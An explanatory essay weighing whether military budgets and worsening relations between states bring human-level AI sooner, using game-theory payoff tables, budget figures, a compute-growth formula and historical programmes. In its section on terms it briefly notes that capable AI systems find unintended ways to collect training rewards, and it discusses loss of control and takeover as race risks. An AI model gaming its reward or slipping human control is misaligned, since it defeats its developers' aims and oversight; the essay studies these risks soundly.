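# Whether Defence Spending and Weaker International Cooperation Speed Up Human-Level AI, and Whether Delay Is Good

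## The two questions and what they rest on

Human-level AI, which researchers also call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build it, and some politicians, especially in the United States, describe its development as a contest that one country will win and another will lose. Critics of that contest argue that rising military budgets and worsening relations between states push governments and companies to build it sooner and less carefully than they otherwise would.

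How much this should worry anyone depends on two questions. Does rivalry between states bring human-level AI sooner? And is sooner worse?

Whether rivalry speeds up human-level AI is a question of cause and effect. The answer depends on where money, chips and researchers go and what they produce, so people with different views on war should reach the same answer from the same evidence. Whether delay is good is only partly a factual question. Delay here means that human-level AI arrives later than it otherwise would have, whatever the cause. Whether it would give people time to make the technology safer is a matter of fact, though a hard one to establish. But people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about how to weigh that extra safety against the deaths in the meantime from diseases that AI might have cured, because that is a question of values.

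They may also mean different things by a good outcome. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher Chalmers (2010), distinguishes how good a future would be for oneself and the people one cares about from how good it would be from a neutral standpoint. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes a similar distinction for states. Racing to build AGI might serve a country's own interest, but to call it morally right, one would also have to show that this country's victory is much better for the world.

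The two questions need separate answers. Evidence that defence spending speeds up AI does not show that the spending does harm, and a person can be convinced that a delay would save lives without knowing whether better diplomacy would bring one about. Rivalry can also do harm without changing when human-level AI arrives. Two developers who would have finished in the same year may each skip safety tests for fear of the other. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also warn that a race could make war between nuclear powers more likely.

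### Terms

Authors define AGI differently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define it as a system that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American policy institute RAND, defines it as a system that can stand in for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Chalmers required only the level of an average human. A forecast of AGI under one definition therefore does not apply to the others. These differences may also help explain why a few scholars maintain that AGI has already arrived, as Rendall and colleagues report, while many others expect it within a decade.

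Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in almost every field. Chalmers required the gap to be at least as wide as the one between the most intelligent human and a mouse. The usual argument that superintelligence would follow human-level AI comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task. A machine better at it than people could design an even better machine, which could do the same, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". It matters for rivalry because a country slightly ahead at the start might end up far ahead. That country might even gain a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world. No one knows whether this would happen, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt it, partly because rivals could steal the leader's models or sabotage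 its data centres.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. This is difficult because developers train systems by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward, as Rendall and colleagues explain. An aligned system can still be harmful, since its developers may intend to dominate their neighbours. A catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a lower threshold, an event as bad as the death of 100 million people.

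An AI race is a contest in which each side speeds up its AI development for fear that a rival will get there first. Some writers use "AI arms race" only for a contest over military superiority, according to *AI race*, a reference entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum. A company that builds quickly because customers will pay is not in an AI race as defined here, because it isn't acting out of fear of a rival. Using a similar test, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum denied in mid-2025 that a race to AGI was under way, on the grounds that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and talent still moved between countries.

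### The security dilemma

A security dilemma is a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another, which responds in kind. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) credits the term to Herz in 1950. The standard treatment is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Jervis. Its best example is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that size could also raid coasts and cut off other countries' trade, so Germany had reason to feel exposed whatever Britain intended. Frontier AI can likewise both strengthen one country's defences against hackers and break into another's. Rendall and colleagues add that outsiders cannot count it as they would count planes or missiles.

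Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, offers two simple models of this situation. Suppose two states each decide whether to race or hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these payoffs to represent how advocates of racing see the choice. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
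| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Trust would not solve this, because a state that was certain its rival would hold back would still do better by racing. Both will hold back only if something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing, or if they expect to face the same choice repeatedly.

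The other picture comes from Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. Hunters who all keep to their posts catch a stag and eat well. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, which he likes less than stag, the rest go hungry. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence has this form, which they call a trust dilemma. A race could end in war or in loss of control over the machine, and even a winner might find that the few people in charge of a superintelligence had escaped every democratic check at home. Their illustrative payoffs are these:

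| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A now earns only 2 by racing, compared with 10 by holding back too. A still does better to race if B races. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one where both states hold back and one where both race, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. On these numbers, A should hold back whenever it thinks the chance that B will hold back is above one in nine. Katzke and Futerman infer that verification, meaning ways for parties to an agreement to check that the others are keeping it, could work even if it were far from perfect.

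That inference depends on how bad it is to be left behind. If the state that holds back alone gets minus 8 instead of 0, A needs slightly better than even odds that the other state will also hold back before restraint makes sense. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited was the strongest driver of the security dilemma. A government that equates losing the race with subjugation will want a great deal of reassurance, even in a stag hunt.

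Scholars disagree about which payoff table fits AI. Abraham and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma. So does *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), which assumes that states care more about being ahead of a rival than about being safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma but abandon it after lowering their estimate of the rewards of racing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that the answer depends on how bad governments believe a loss of control would be, so the game can change as those beliefs change.

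*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argued that both games are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. Jervis also saw part of this problem, noting that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a government that trusts its present counterpart may still arm against the next one.

### Tomasik's argument

Brian Tomasik combined these ideas into one argument in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent suffering on a very large scale. He wrote it partly for donors who might wonder whether promoting good relations between states was worth funding.

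The argument starts with who will build human-level AI. Tomasik saw a decent chance that governments would do it first. Because advanced AI bears on national security, the militaries of powerful countries were unlikely to leave it in private hands permanently. Tomasik expected the American military to confiscate the project from Google or Facebook at some point, unless it was already ahead in secret. The Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, suggested that the American government can achieve technical breakthroughs when it tries hard. But AI might improve too abruptly for any government to see it coming, or the developers might stay hidden or move to a country where nobody could take them over.

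Governments are more inclined to use AI as a weapon when relations between their countries are worse, and Tomasik believed that whoever built the first AI could take over the world. Hostility also affects whose wishes the AI would serve. One proposal at the time was to have an AI act on what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed, but Tomasik doubted that a government in a cold war would agree to include the enemy's wishes.

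A race then rewards risk-taking, since a team that skimps on safety improves its odds of winning. Tomasik granted that competition often does good and that arms races generally speed up innovation, which is welcome when the innovation is useful and safe, but he did not think general AI was such a case. He therefore thought cooperation between states could matter a good deal for how AI turns out, and he suggested that arms-control treaties, better verification, stronger international institutions and trade might help. He still guessed that direct technical research on safe AI had higher expected value.

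The argument depends on some of these links more than others. The point about risk-taking would hold even if governments never took over AI development, because companies can race too. The belief that whoever builds human-level AI first could take over the world matters much more, and the essay gives little support for it. Without that belief, a lead in AI is an advantage like many others, and desperate measures are harder to justify. The conclusion is also more about how carefully AI is built than how soon. Tomasik did not estimate how much sooner hostility would bring AI, and he remarked that rivals who stop sharing knowledge might even slow down.

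Others had expected an arms race before him. Shulman (2011) observed that humanity might choose to restrict or slow advanced AI, but that the prospect of overwhelming military advantage could lead states to do the opposite. Shulman drew on Chalmers, who had discussed with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, whether the American military or another branch of government might try to prevent AI of human level or beyond, given the dangers. The consensus was that they would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power would develop it first. By this reasoning, Chalmers wrote, the American government would see far greater risks in Chinese AI than in its own. Tomasik quotes the passage but asks whether it is wise to publicise the idea of a race at all.

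One conversation in a footnote is poor evidence of what a government would do. The reasoning is more interesting, because it leaves out one of the four outcomes in a prisoner's dilemma. As Chalmers tells it, the group considered the United States holding back while other countries pressed on, but nobody raised the case in which everyone holds back. Jervis found the same gap in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would follow if Britain built a line, if Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did.

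The first step of the argument has not held so far. As of December 2026, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead frontier AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress did recommend a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, but Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. This hardly refutes Tomasik, because he was considering the long run and thought governments might settle for a close partnership with a company.

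While companies are the ones building AI, hostility between states can affect its development only through them. Governments can pay companies, restrict their trade or relax the rules they operate under. Abraham and colleagues point to export controls and investment restrictions that successive American administrations have already used. Companies can also invoke the foreign rival for their own benefit, as OpenAI did, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, when it argued against regulation of its use of copyrighted material.

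### The steps of the judgment

Anyone who wants to reach a verdict has to answer these questions, in this order:

1. How much defence money reaches frontier AI, and does it add noticeably to effective compute, that is, computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms?
2. When states stop cooperating, does AI development speed up or slow down?
3. When do rivals cut safety, and when do they choose to slow down?
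4. If a rival is going to race, must a state race too?
5. Would a delay make catastrophe less likely, and by how much?
6. How does the verdict on delay change with what one values?
7. Could rivals agree on pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, and could each check that the others were complying?

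## How far defence spending speeds up frontier AI

A larger military budget speeds up frontier AI only if some of the money, or some effect of it, reaches the companies that build the models. Governments can fund AI research directly or buy AI products, which gives the companies revenue to spend on their next model. Investors who expect such contracts may also put money into the companies. But military projects can slow civilian AI development by competing for the same chips, electricity and engineers.

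Most military spending has nothing to do with any of these, so the total reveals little about AI. In the draft American defence budget for 2027, pay and benefits for service members come to $202.9 billion and shipbuilding to $42 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. Another $203 billion goes to research, development and testing, which in a defence budget mostly means work on particular weapons, such as the F-35 fighter.

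### The American request and what became of it

The Trump administration asked Congress for $1.5 trillion in defence spending for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Of this, $1.15 trillion was to go through the ordinary annual budget. The other $350 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a Senate majority pass a budget bill without votes from the other party.

Much of the money that looks like AI spending was meant for one small office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). It received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for 2027, an increase of 24,070% according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. That percentage exaggerates the change, because DAWG took over from Replicator, a Biden-era program to acquire thousands of cheap drones, and other parts of the Pentagon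 were already buying similar things. Officials had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems across the department in fiscal 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. The nearest equivalent for 2027 is $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and "contested logistics", which means moving supplies under attack. The two categories may not match exactly, but if they do, the 2027 request was four times the previous year's.

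Little of this would pay for frontier AI. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, told reporters that the roughly $70 billion for drones and counter-drone weapons was "all going into existing systems and technologies". DAWG does test AI software for coordinating many autonomous machines at once, but better control of a drone swarm doesn't obviously bring a general-purpose model closer.

Congress has so far enacted none of the increase. Only $1 billion of DAWG's $54.6 billion was in the ordinary budget, and the remaining 98% depended on reconciliation. In July House Republicans proposed a reconciliation plan with $60 billion for defence instead of $350 billion. The House adopted the budget resolution for it by two votes, but the Senate did not vote on one before the November elections (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January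 2027, and Republicans will then be unable to use reconciliation to pass the money. According to *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026), the full $1.5 trillion looked unlikely even with weeks left to pass it.

The ordinary budget has not passed either. Congress is funding the government through a stopgap that expires on 11 December 2026 (Heckman, 2026, *House defers potential shutdown with a stopgap spending bill*). If Congress extends it, most programmes will by default keep their current funding and new ones will get none. The White House has therefore asked for exceptions for 22 Pentagon programmes (Rosenberg, 2026, *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding*). The Senate committee's draft for the full year gives DAWG an extra $3 billion. Even if that comes on top of the $1 billion in the ordinary budget, the group would get about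 a fourteenth of what the Pentagon wanted.

Money from reconciliation also takes a long time to reach anyone. Almost a year after Congress passed a reconciliation law in 2025, the Pentagon had committed only half of the law's defence money, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The committee also doubts that one-off sums persuade companies to invest in research and factories, because companies want steady orders first.

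### Europe, NATO and China

European countries are also spending more. European Union members spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly double the figure a decade earlier, according to *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment could reconfigure the AI race* (Bego, 2026), a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House. In June 2025, NATO members agreed to raise defence and related spending to 5% of national income by 2035, including 3.5% for the armed forces themselves. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which tracks military budgets, put NATO's combined spending at about $1.5 trillion in 2024, most of it American, and China's at an estimated $314 billion.

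It is much harder to find out how much of this spending goes to AI. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) estimated from procurement records that China's armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems. The estimate predates the current generation of language models, and the true figure is probably a good deal higher now.

Bego expects the defence boom to change who takes part in AI more than how fast the leaders move. The paper distinguishes the race to build the most capable models from the races to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it. European defence money mostly supports finding uses. Helsing in Germany and Tekever in Portugal, two of the continent's most valuable young technology companies, work mainly on military AI. Israel and Ukraine have turned battlefield experience into exports. Bego thinks such spending could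 help smaller countries catch up, partly because engineers who gather around defence firms later take their ideas elsewhere. This may affect later attempts at cooperation, since more countries would have a stake in AI. But smaller countries can catch up without human-level AI arriving any sooner, and Bego leaves human-level AI out of the analysis.

### Research funding and contracts

The best available estimate of Pentagon spending on AI comes from Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons. In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he estimated that AI made up roughly 1% of the Pentagon's budget. The administration's request for 2027 was 44% higher than the previous year's spending, which implies that the budget was a little over $1 trillion when Scharre spoke and that about $10 billion of it went to AI.

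Scharre used the figure to argue that the United States and China are competing to put AI to use faster, and are not in an arms race over AI spending. In Scharre's view, the winner will be the one whose armed forces are better at changing how they work. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the American military an "AI-first" force, according to an essay by Peter Quaranto for the Kroc Institute. That strategy is also mainly about adoption, which can start with models that already exist.

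The estimate predates the 2027 request. If Congress had passed that request, the share would have been closer to 4 or 5%, counting all $54.6 billion for DAWG as AI. As things stand, 1% is probably still about right.

Frontier AI companies earn money from the military. The Pentagon signed contracts worth an estimated $53 billion with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022, according to Bego. Almost none of that can have been for large language models, since ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. In 2025 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each agreed to supply AI to the American military. That December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give three million staff access to commercial models. The main contracts of July 2025 were worth up to $200 million per company, so four of them at full value would total $800 million.

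The largest technology companies are spending far more than that. Fortune reported in October 2026, in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The upper figures total $740 billion, and the four Pentagon contracts together would cover about nine hours of spending at that rate. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025.

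A dispute in early 2026 offers a rough test of how much military business matters to a frontier AI company. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how the military could use the company's products, and in March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Nine months later Anthropic is still a leading frontier AI company, so military revenue was evidently not what kept it at the frontier. The Pentagon may matter more to a company with fewer customers, and a government can hurt a company in ways other than cancelling orders.

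### Private investment that follows public money

Defence spending could speed up frontier AI more if it also attracted private money. Young defence companies in the United States and Europe raised about $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. Private defence investment of all kinds passed $48 billion for the year. Bego attributes the surge largely to the promise of government spending and to interest in AI on the battlefield. Much of the money went to makers of autonomous drones. Some of it might otherwise have gone to civilian AI, in which case defence spending could slow progress on frontier models.

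*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) provides the most careful evidence on whether public research money attracts or displaces private money. A simple comparison of industries would mislead, because governments may favour those that were about to grow anyway. The paper therefore uses changes in defence research funding that are unrelated to an industry's prospects. Military research spending rises and falls with events such as the attacks of September 2001, and some industries always receive more of it than others. The economists used these patterns to predict how much defence research money each industry in each country would get, and used the predictions to isolate the effect of public funding on later private research. The data cover industries across the rich countries of the OECD and individual firms in France.

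Moretti and colleagues estimate that when government-funded research in an industry or firm rises by 10%, privately funded research there rises by 5 to 6%. An early version of their paper put the rise at 4.3%, according to a summary by ITIF (2019), an American think tank that studies technology policy. The extra private research raised productivity. More public funding for an industry in one country also led to more private research in the same industry abroad. So if American defence spending did speed up AI, foreign companies, perhaps including Chinese ones, would probably benefit too.

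These percentages don't carry over easily to frontier AI because they describe industries in which government paid for a noticeable part of research and budgets changed by moderate amounts. DAWG's budget request was 242 times its previous budget. Applying the estimate to that increase would imply that private research should grow more than fifteenfold, which is absurd. The study does give good reason to reject the idea that each public dollar replaces a private one. If every defence dollar spent on frontier AI attracted one private dollar, the effect would double, but it could still be small.

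### Competition for chips, power and engineers

Spending more on AI doesn't always produce more of it. If factories cannot make more advanced chips this year, a new buyer pushes up the price and takes chips from someone else. The same goes for grid connections and for the small number of people who know how to train a frontier model. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Goolsbee found a similar effect in American research as a whole. Because the supply of scientists grows slowly, much of the government's research money went into higher pay for those already working, especially in fields close to defence such as physics and aeronautics. He concluded that earlier estimates of what such funding achieves could be 30 to 50% too high.

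Drones probably compete little for these resources, because a cheap drone carries a small processor rather than the large chips used in data centres. The military competes more directly with AI companies when it wants its own data centres or hires the same engineers. On present figures, the military accounts for a small share of AI spending, so the displacement must be small.

Governments can also help increase supply. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital lends money to manufacturers of critical technology, and the administration asked to expand this lending from $1.5 billion to $20.2 billion. Loans for chip factories might eventually help civilian developers more than any AI contract would. But factories take years to build, and Breaking Defense reported that all but $216 million of the request also depended on budget reconciliation.

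### How much time the money could buy

A simple formula turns these sums into days. Suppose effective compute, the algorithm-adjusted measure of computing power, grows by a factor G every year. If it starts at E, it reaches E × Gᵗ after t years. Now suppose that AI spending rises permanently by a factor m, and that effective compute rises in the same proportion, to m × E × Gᵗ. Any given level then arrives earlier by the time it would have taken ordinary growth to multiply effective compute by m. In years, this is:

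time gained = ln(m) / ln(G)

If G is 4 and planned spending is $740 billion, adding the entire $54.6 billion raises spending by 7.4%, so m is 1.074. The logarithm of 1.074 is 0.071 and the logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.051 years, or 19 days.

Effective compute has probably been growing faster than fourfold a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Another of the group's studies that year, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives a G of about 13. These estimates are two years old, but progress does not seem to have slowed. In September 2026, in *AI is getting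 cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was also falling about 13-fold a year. That estimate is for the cost of running models rather than training them, so its match with G is a coincidence.

| Extra spending per year | Increase over $740 billion | Time gained if G = 4 | Time gained if G = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
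| $3 billion (the Senate draft's addition for DAWG) | 0.4% | 1 day | about half a day |
| $5.5 billion (a tenth of the DAWG request) | 0.7% | 2 days | 1 day |
| $10 billion (about 1% of the Pentagon's budget) | 1.4% | 4 days | 2 days |
| $54.6 billion (the whole DAWG request) | 7.4% | 19 days | 10 days |
| $740 billion (a doubling) | 100% | 6 months | 3 months |

A given sum brings AI forward by less time when AI is already improving quickly, because ordinary progress would soon deliver the same gain. The column for G = 4 is still useful because part of the recent growth comes from companies spending far more each year, which they cannot do forever. If spending levelled off, effective compute would still grow through better algorithms and cheaper chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that the computing power one dollar buys doubles about every two years, which is a factor of 1.4 a year. Multiplied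 by a yearly gain of 2.8 times from algorithms, that gives a G of about four.

Several of the formula's assumptions exaggerate the effect of defence spending. It counts every dollar as spending on computing power for frontier AI, but most of DAWG's money would buy drones. It also counts the increase as lasting, but the 2027 request might have been a one-year surge. And it leaves out competition for scarce chips. If military orders took 1% of the computing power that frontier developers would otherwise have had, the same arithmetic gives a delay of one and a half to three days.

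Other assumptions make the effect look too small. The $740 billion includes Amazon's warehouses and the data centres that serve existing customers, so less of it goes into building new models, and an extra dollar spent there has a larger effect. If that part is a fifth, or $148 billion, adding all $54.6 billion to it would gain six to twelve weeks, and adding a tenth of the $54.6 billion would gain five to ten days.

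More money might raise the rate of progress as well as the level, since researchers with more computing power can run more experiments and find better algorithms. If human-level AI is three years away and 7.4% more spending makes all progress 7.4% faster, it would arrive about 75 days sooner. A tenth of that increase would bring it forward by about eight days. Assuming that progress speeds up in proportion to spending is generous, because research usually speeds up by less than the increase in its budget.

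Human-level AI may also depend on an idea that nobody has had yet. More computing power might help people find it, but the formula cannot measure how much it would help.

I think the strongest argument that these figures are too low is that governments might rescue the AI market, a possibility Bego describes. Investors have begun to doubt that frontier AI will earn back what companies are spending on it. If they lose confidence, spending could fall sharply, and governments that see AI as vital to national security would be under pressure to step in. By the formula, halving spending would delay AI by three to six months, so a rescue that prevented this would bring AI forward by the same amount compared with no rescue. Guarantees and loans could do this at a fraction of the cost of the investment they protect. No such rescue has taken place, and it is hard to tell whether rivalry would be the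 main reason for one, since governments also rescue industries to protect jobs and savings.

### Four earlier programmes

We can check this arithmetic against earlier government efforts to speed up a technology in order to beat a rival. The Manhattan Project and Apollo are the usual examples of success. In a 2009 comparison for the Congressional Research Service, Stine put the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $22 billion and that of Apollo at about $98 billion, in 2008 dollars. Each took about 0.4% of American national income in its most expensive year.

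The Manhattan Project produced an atomic bomb in 1945, less than seven years after chemists in Berlin discovered fission. Because the American government feared a German bomb, it paid for several ways of making bomb material at once, before anyone knew which would work. It is hard to imagine a peacetime government doing that, so the rivalry probably sped up the bomb by years. But Germany had decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb programme, and work at Los Alamos continued even after an Allied intelligence mission found evidence of this in late 1944.

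President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person in space. He wanted to beat the Soviet Union, and told the head of NASA in private the following year, "I'm not that interested in space." Apollo astronauts landed in 1969, but NASA's budget had been falling since the middle of the decade, and the last crew left the Moon in 1972. Apollo also shows how military and space orders can build up a young industry. By a common estimate, its guidance computer used about 60% of the integrated circuits that American factories made in 1963, a far larger share than any government buys of AI chips today.

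ARPANET owed much less to a race than Apollo did. President Eisenhower's government set up the agency behind it in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, so rivalry explains why the agency existed and had money. But the network began in 1969 as a way for researchers to share expensive computers, and its builders were not racing a foreign competitor. It cost a few million dollars a year at first. The internet that grew out of it probably changed the world more than Apollo did.

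The closest precedent for a race to human-level AI is the competition between Japan and the United States in the 1980s. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason, at a cost of about $400 million. American researchers warned that Japan would come to dominate computing. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years, according to Roland and Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA promised a self-driving vehicle, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the navy manage battles.

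Neither country achieved machine intelligence. DARPA cut back its self-driving vehicle project and turned towards faster computers, while Japan's machines sold poorly. Some of the American money paid for useful work, including early research at Carnegie Mellon University on steering a vehicle with a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI. Rivalry had raised the budget, but researchers lacked the methods, data and computing power to deliver what they had promised.

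Four cases are weak evidence, especially since they are well known partly for being dramatic. Still, the Manhattan Project and Apollo had two advantages that Strategic Computing lacked. Scientists understood the basic physics, and the government paid for nearly everything, so more spending directly sped up the work. Frontier AI has something like the first advantage, since developers have found that more computing power reliably yields better models, and this is a reason not to expect another Strategic Computing. But because the method works, private companies are already paying for it, and a government can add only a little to what they spend.

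Even a programme as large as the Manhattan Project would now add only modestly to AI spending. The Senate committee's figures imply an American national income of about $33 trillion, of which 0.4% is some $130 billion a year. Adding that to the companies' $740 billion would gain three to six weeks by the formula. A government could gain more time by making companies pool the machines they already have. If three companies with equal computing power combined theirs in a single project, it would have three times the computing power of any one of them, which is worth five to ten months on the same arithmetic. The companies would lose the benefit of trying different approaches, and they might work badly together. But pooling would need almost no new defence spending, so anyone watching the military budget would have little warning of it.

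## What weaker international cooperation does to the pace

Bad relations between states affect the pace of AI through more than military budgets. Governments that distrust each other also restrict trade in chips, turn away each other's students and discourage joint research. These measures slow AI down by leaving developers with fewer ideas, people and machines. But distrust also gives governments and companies reasons to hurry. They may start programmes that duplicate a rival's, approve data centres faster or drop safety rules.

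Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that rival teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI, so a race would make the outcome less safe. Tomasik replied in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that the same teams would not share what they learned about making AI more capable either. Less sharing would then reduce speed as well as safety, and Tomasik could not tell what the net effect would be.

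Worse relations between countries may not reduce the sharing of safety research and capability research equally. Frontier companies already hide their best training methods from competitors in the same city, so worse relations can hardly reduce that sharing. They publish safety research more freely because it reveals less that competitors can use. Hostility therefore probably puts more American safety sharing at risk than capability sharing. But Chinese companies publish many of their models and describe how they trained them, and American developers would lose something if this stopped.

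### What would settle the sign

The date of human-level AI depends mainly on how fast the leading country progresses. Slowing the country in second place changes that date only if that country would have overtaken the leader, if its work helps the leader, or if the leader reacts to how close its rival is.

Suppose lost cooperation multiplies the leader's resources by m and the productivity of those resources by k. If progress is proportional to both, the leader's pace is multiplied by m × k. For example, if isolation makes research 2% less productive, k is 0.98, and the leader needs a little over 2% more resources to keep the same pace.

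Estimating k would require comparing researchers who lost foreign partners with similar researchers who kept theirs. Estimating m would require knowing whether American companies spend more when China catches up than they would for commercial reasons alone. The best natural experiment so far is the release of R1, a strong and cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 20 January 2025, but it leaves the question largely open. Microsoft had announced $80 billion of data-centre spending more than two weeks earlier. OpenAI and its partners announced their $500 billion Stargate project a day after the release, too soon for it to have been a response. Investors at first expected a cheap model to reduce demand for chips, and Nvidia lost 17% of its market value in one day.

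### Ideas and people

The evidence on k is better, though most of it covers science in general. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues, 2024) used CVs and publication records to compare changes in the careers of ethnically Chinese scientists with changes in other scientists' careers over the same years. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who entered became 4% less likely to stay in the United States afterwards. Ethnically Chinese scientists already working in the United States became 2 to 6% less productive. Scientists in China cited American work less, but their output did not fall.

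AlShebli, Memon, Evans and Rahwan studied AI directly in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2024), using records of more than 350,000 scientists and five million papers. They matched papers by US-Chinese teams with similar papers from one country alone and found that the joint papers had more impact. This may be because better researchers attract foreign partners more easily, an explanation that matching cannot fully rule out. Joint papers were also fairly rare even when relations were good, so losing them could do only limited harm.

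Top AI researchers have become more likely to work in China, but it is unclear how much hostility contributed. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked authors at a leading AI conference, found that the share of top researchers working in the United States fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while China's share rose from 11% to 28%. Over the same period, China also trained far more AI researchers and its companies offered better jobs. Few Chinese researchers who had already settled in America left. Of 100 leading Chinese researchers at American institutions in 2019, the Carnegie Endowment found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

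### Chips

American export controls have a larger and clearer effect, at least on China. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later.

Estimates of China's computing power differ because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips, estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Customs and production data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* imply that about 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts chips that Chinese companies use through the cloud, and estimates China's share at about an eighth of the world total.

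Smuggled chips make up a good deal of China's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the amount smuggled in two ways. The first adds up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022.) It then lowers the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and raises it to account for undetected cases, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each one sells. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

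That median is about a third of China's total computing power, so smuggling gave the country roughly 50% more than it would otherwise have had. This equals two to three and a half months of progress by the formula used for defence spending. The interval is wide mainly because the detection rate is close to a guess.

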